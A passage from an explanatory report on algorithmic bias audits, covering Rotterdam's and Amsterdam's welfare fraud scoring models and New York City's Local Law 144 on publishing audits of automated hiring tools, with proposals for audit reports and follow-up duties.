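These tests also separated a trait's own effect from those of correlated traits. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but changing only whether someone had a child produced a factor of 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from related variables, such as the length of a person's relationships. Other traits partly hid the effect of sex. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only a person's sex changed the score by almost 0.02.

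The training data had serious faults. Age was the most important variable, and being young raised the score, but the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some people were in the data because of anonymous tips or investigations aimed at particular groups, so the model may have learned whom the city had suspected in the past.

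Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model performed 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken a rule. The code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. An auditor who checked only that a bias test existed would have passed the model on that point.

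van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its categories. The list of variables would certainly have justified suspicion, since around 20 of them concerned language. But it would not have shown the size of any effect, or that parenthood mattered little by itself. An outside tester could not have submitted matched pairs either, because the city scored only its own recipients. Investigation records might have shown that officials checked women more often than men, but not the hidden part of the effect or the shortage of young people in the training data.

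The journalists could not establish whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because the city withheld the labels showing who had broken a rule. Some of their altered records may also have described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Most tests on a synthetic data set gave similar results, but the findings are a better description of how the model treated its training data than of how it treated Rotterdam's residents.

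Rotterdam was no longer using the model when their investigation was published. According to the Pulitzer Center, a US journalism non-profit, the city had paused it in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned of biased results. Those auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence that it was harmless.

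### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model. Its system, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model that is relatively easy to interpret. A public list of its inputs would have raised far fewer questions than a list of Rotterdam's.

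Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators reviewed the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. These figures for the first version come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

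| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship. But among people who needed no investigation, the difference was 70%. The two results differ because investigators judged that 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, but only 40% of the others. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If investigators found fault more readily with foreigners' applications, even the 70% may be too low.

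To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. The new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city had not tested for bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports found it only by running additional comparisons.

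In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In the earlier test, men had been more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also increased the number of investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

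There were probably too many investigations because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a quarter of all applicants, a 22% difference would give a z-score of 2.3, or only 1.7 if the model wrongly flagged 15%.

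The pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. That might have settled the question, but it would have exposed more people to wrongful investigations. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

An outsider could not have measured these error rates, because they depended on investigators reviewing the flagged applications. Even the journalists, who had several versions of the model and its documentation, could not calculate them from the model alone. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge.

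The arrangement required trust, since the city could have returned false figures. The journalists saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But when the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce the earlier results or the way it had divided the data between training and testing. An independent observer at the tests could have protected against false figures, but the city would still have needed better records to repeat its work.

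Amsterdam also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. After the pilot, the city returned to using caseworkers for this screening. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

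## Publishing and enforcing audits: New York City's hiring law

An audit of hiring software does little for job applicants if the employer can keep the results private. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to publish audit results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law's effects, no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and a state auditor have since collected enough evidence to judge how well the publication requirement works.

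### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the quoted phrase to employers that do one of three things:

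- rely on the output alone;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion;
- use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a person's judgement.

In the running example, the recruiter rejects the woman in sixtieth place based on her rank alone, so the law seems to apply. But if the employer claims its recruiters give more weight to experience than to rank, it can conclude that the software needs no audit.

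The auditor must be able to exercise objective judgement. Someone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool does not qualify. Neither does anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor can arrange an audit of its own product.

The auditor calculates selection rates and 23 impact ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of these. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must state how many people had an unknown sex or ethnicity, and may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

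The law does not require figures for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. One of the department's sample tables, for a tool that scores applicants' "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

Audit data should come from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, adds that the employers in the pool need not have hired for similar jobs. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. The department does not define "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data. Auditors cannot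 infer applicants' ethnicity from other information.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each category. The employer needs a new audit every year. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

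The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so one violation a day at the top rate would cost about $547,500 a year.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). By September 2024, a crowdsourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted reports, though two had since removed them (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

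These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. If no public report can be found, the employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the rule, or may have posted the report where nobody would look. It may also not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have seen the results and chosen not to publish them. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance" because they could count the employers that had complied but not the ones that had failed to.

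### What the published audits showed

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, analysed every audit the team could find up to early November 2024. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The city has no central collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

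In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

An earlier count looked much more favourable, with 96% of 386 ratios above 0.8 in the 13 different reports collected for *Null Compliance*. The two results are compatible because this one counts ratios and the 53% figure counts audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios, but three equal 1 by definition because they belong to the groups with the highest rates. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56).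 The 53% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Neither figure represents hiring software in general, because employers with bad results had a reason not to publish.

Missing data made the ratios less reliable still. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

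selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

One of the department's sample tables shows why this matters most for small groups. It lists 2,571 applicants whose sex and ethnicity are known and 250 others. The ratio for women is 0.98, but it could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. For the 41 Native American applicants, the ratio is 0.85 but could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78, so readers can learn almost nothing about them from the published figure.

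On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The reports were also hard to compare. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the job involved in 62%. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Without version numbers, a reader could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of the tool, the applicants or the data.

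Some reports gave almost no information about the tool. About 16% used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are the same on average for every group, however the real software behaves. In other cases, several employers posted identical figures. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on the vendor HireVue's tools probably drew on the same analyses, though this was not clear from any of them.

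Companies nonetheless made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

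### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It published its findings on 2 December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

The department had received only two complaints in the review period, according to Hoodline (2026). To find out why, the state's auditors called 311, the city's helpline, and tried to complain about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department (nine of 12, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

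The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law and produced the HireVue audits with identical figures.

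The department has not confirmed the 17 potential violations, but reviewers who worked from the same reports should not have differed so widely. The department did not use the workbook it had for such reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office.

The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the miscount. The department chose all 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so its review could not have found an employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

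### Why so little happened

Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and there is no formal way to challenge that decision. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research finding that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

An audit with a low ratio leads to no penalty under Local Law 144, but publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost the employer far more than the fine. An employer that publishes nothing avoids that risk and is unlikely to be caught. If it had a 1% chance of a $547,500 fine, its expected cost would be about $5,500, compared with the $50,000 audit fee in the earlier example.

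The department mostly waited for complaints, but applicants rarely had enough information to make one. It asks people to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, and someone who never received the required notice may not know that the employer used a tool. Violations of the notice rule are therefore the hardest for applicants to report.

*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could have acted without complaints and rarely did. The department was also badly prepared. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described the department's approach as "education-first".

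Pooled data can hide the employer that an audit ought to identify. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine select 30% of each group. The tenth sets a higher cut-off for a test on which women score lower, and selects 30% of men but 15% of women. The pooled rates are 30% for men and 28.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95. All ten employers can post that figure, including the tenth, whose own ratio is 0.5.

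Vendors usually hold the data and control the software, but the law puts the duty to audit on employers. *Null Compliance* explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. An employer is therefore responsible for the audit of a system that neither it nor its auditor may be able to inspect.

### The city's response

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That lack of evidence means little, because there were only two complaints in two years and a helpline misdirected most callers. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, technical help with reviewing audits, and demonstrations of the tools.

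It refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It said it might look at some of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, but declined to investigate them all. These refusals left the main weakness in place, because better complaint handling cannot help applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain.

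Soon afterwards, in early 2026, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to businesses from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department asks. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

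The requirements seem to have changed little. In July 2026 the official page for the rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed only the 2023 version. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend Local Law 144. A council bill that Hoodline reported in May would create an office to run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. The department could do a good deal more under the present rules, for instance by asking large employers which tools they use and demanding evidence from those that claim the law does not cover them.

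### What a public audit report should contain

New York's experience suggests the following minimum for a report on a hiring tool. Most of it follows recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues.

| Content | Does Local Law 144 require it? | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version, vendor, auditor and date of first use | Only the date of first use | Compare one year with the next |
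| Jobs covered, and the cut-off the employer really uses | No | See who actually lost an interview |
| The employer's own results, separate from pooled data | No | Judge this employer |
| Applicants, rates and ratios for each group, with intervals | Yes, but without intervals | Tell a real gap from chance |
| Number of applicants in unknown groups, and their selection rate | Only the number | Estimate how wrong the ratios could be |
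| Evidence that the score predicts performance in the job | No | Judge whether a gap is justified |
| The auditor's conclusion, the rule behind it and the employer's response | No | Find out whether anything changed |

Employers and vendors raised several objections to the law before it took effect. An executive at the assessment company Talogy argued that an impact ratio does not show whether a score measures what it should (its validity), and would therefore give "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results" (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). This is a good argument for publishing evidence of validity beside the ratio.

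Burrows (2026), a leading defender of discrimination law and former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, asks for the same evidence in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Civil rights advocates and test developers could therefore both support the sixth row of the table, although a vendor with no evidence of validity would presumably object.

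Cost is a more serious objection. In *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, the employment lawyers Freedberg, Ray and Paretti predicted that the law would make many tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points to increasingly complex state and local rules, including Illinois's separate notice requirements for AI in employment. A standard machine-readable form would reduce the extra work, and the auditor already needs most of the table's contents to do the calculations properly. Validity studies are expensive, but a vendor could conduct one for each type of job and share it with its customers.

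Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to send each report to the enforcing agency, which would publish it and keep earlier reports. Employers would have to register a compliant audit before using a covered tool. These changes would end the long searches for reports and stop companies from quietly replacing them. They would not solve null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register. To address this, the city could require every large employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement naming the software and giving the reason for any exemption it claims. The EU's AI Act already requires suppliers to document such a claim. The department could then check a sample of the statements against what recruiters do.

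### What should follow a bad finding

Local Law 144 does not require any action after a bad audit result. In its answers to common questions, the department refers employers to other discrimination laws, and it passes claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. But a low impact ratio on a website is not a claim, so it can stay there for a year without anyone having to explain it.

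An automatic ban on tools with a ratio below 0.8 would be too crude. In the department's sample audit of a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American women, seven of whom the tool selected. One more selection would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. With 20 comparisons in each audit, many tools would be banned because of chance results in small groups. A ban would also give employers a strong reason to choose favourable data or claim to be exempt.

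A duty to respond would work better. If a ratio is low and chance is an unlikely explanation, or if the same group does badly year after year, the employer would have a fixed period to publish one of three answers:

- The figure is wrong, with the corrected data.
- The disparity is justified, with evidence that the criterion predicts job performance and that the employer looked for an equally good alternative with less effect on the group.
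- The employer has changed or withdrawn the tool, with the results of a new test.

An employer that did not answer adequately would have to stop using the tool, and the department would send the file to the Commission on Human Rights. The EU's Digital Services Act gives large platforms a month to respond to an auditor's recommendations. Hiring data may take longer to check, but an employer should be able to answer within two or three months.

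For the applicant with the career gap, the employer would have to show that people with such gaps perform worse in the job. If it couldn't, it would have to remove the criterion and could then invite the applicants who had lost an interview because of it to reapply.

Employers would object that a published answer helps people sue them. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, legal protection for companies that disclose problems in an audit. Full immunity would be unfair to applicants who have already missed out on jobs. A reasonable compromise would be to reduce the fines for an employer that promptly publishes a bad result and fixes the cause, but leave applicants' claims for compensation intact. The fine for publishing no audit would have to exceed the cost of publishing a bad result, and the department would have to impose it often enough for employers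 to notice.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, so rejected applicants would have to bring most federal claims themselves, and few can afford a statistician. The city's Human Rights Law does not depend on federal enforcement, so the Commission on Human Rights could open investigations based on published audits without waiting for an applicant to complain.
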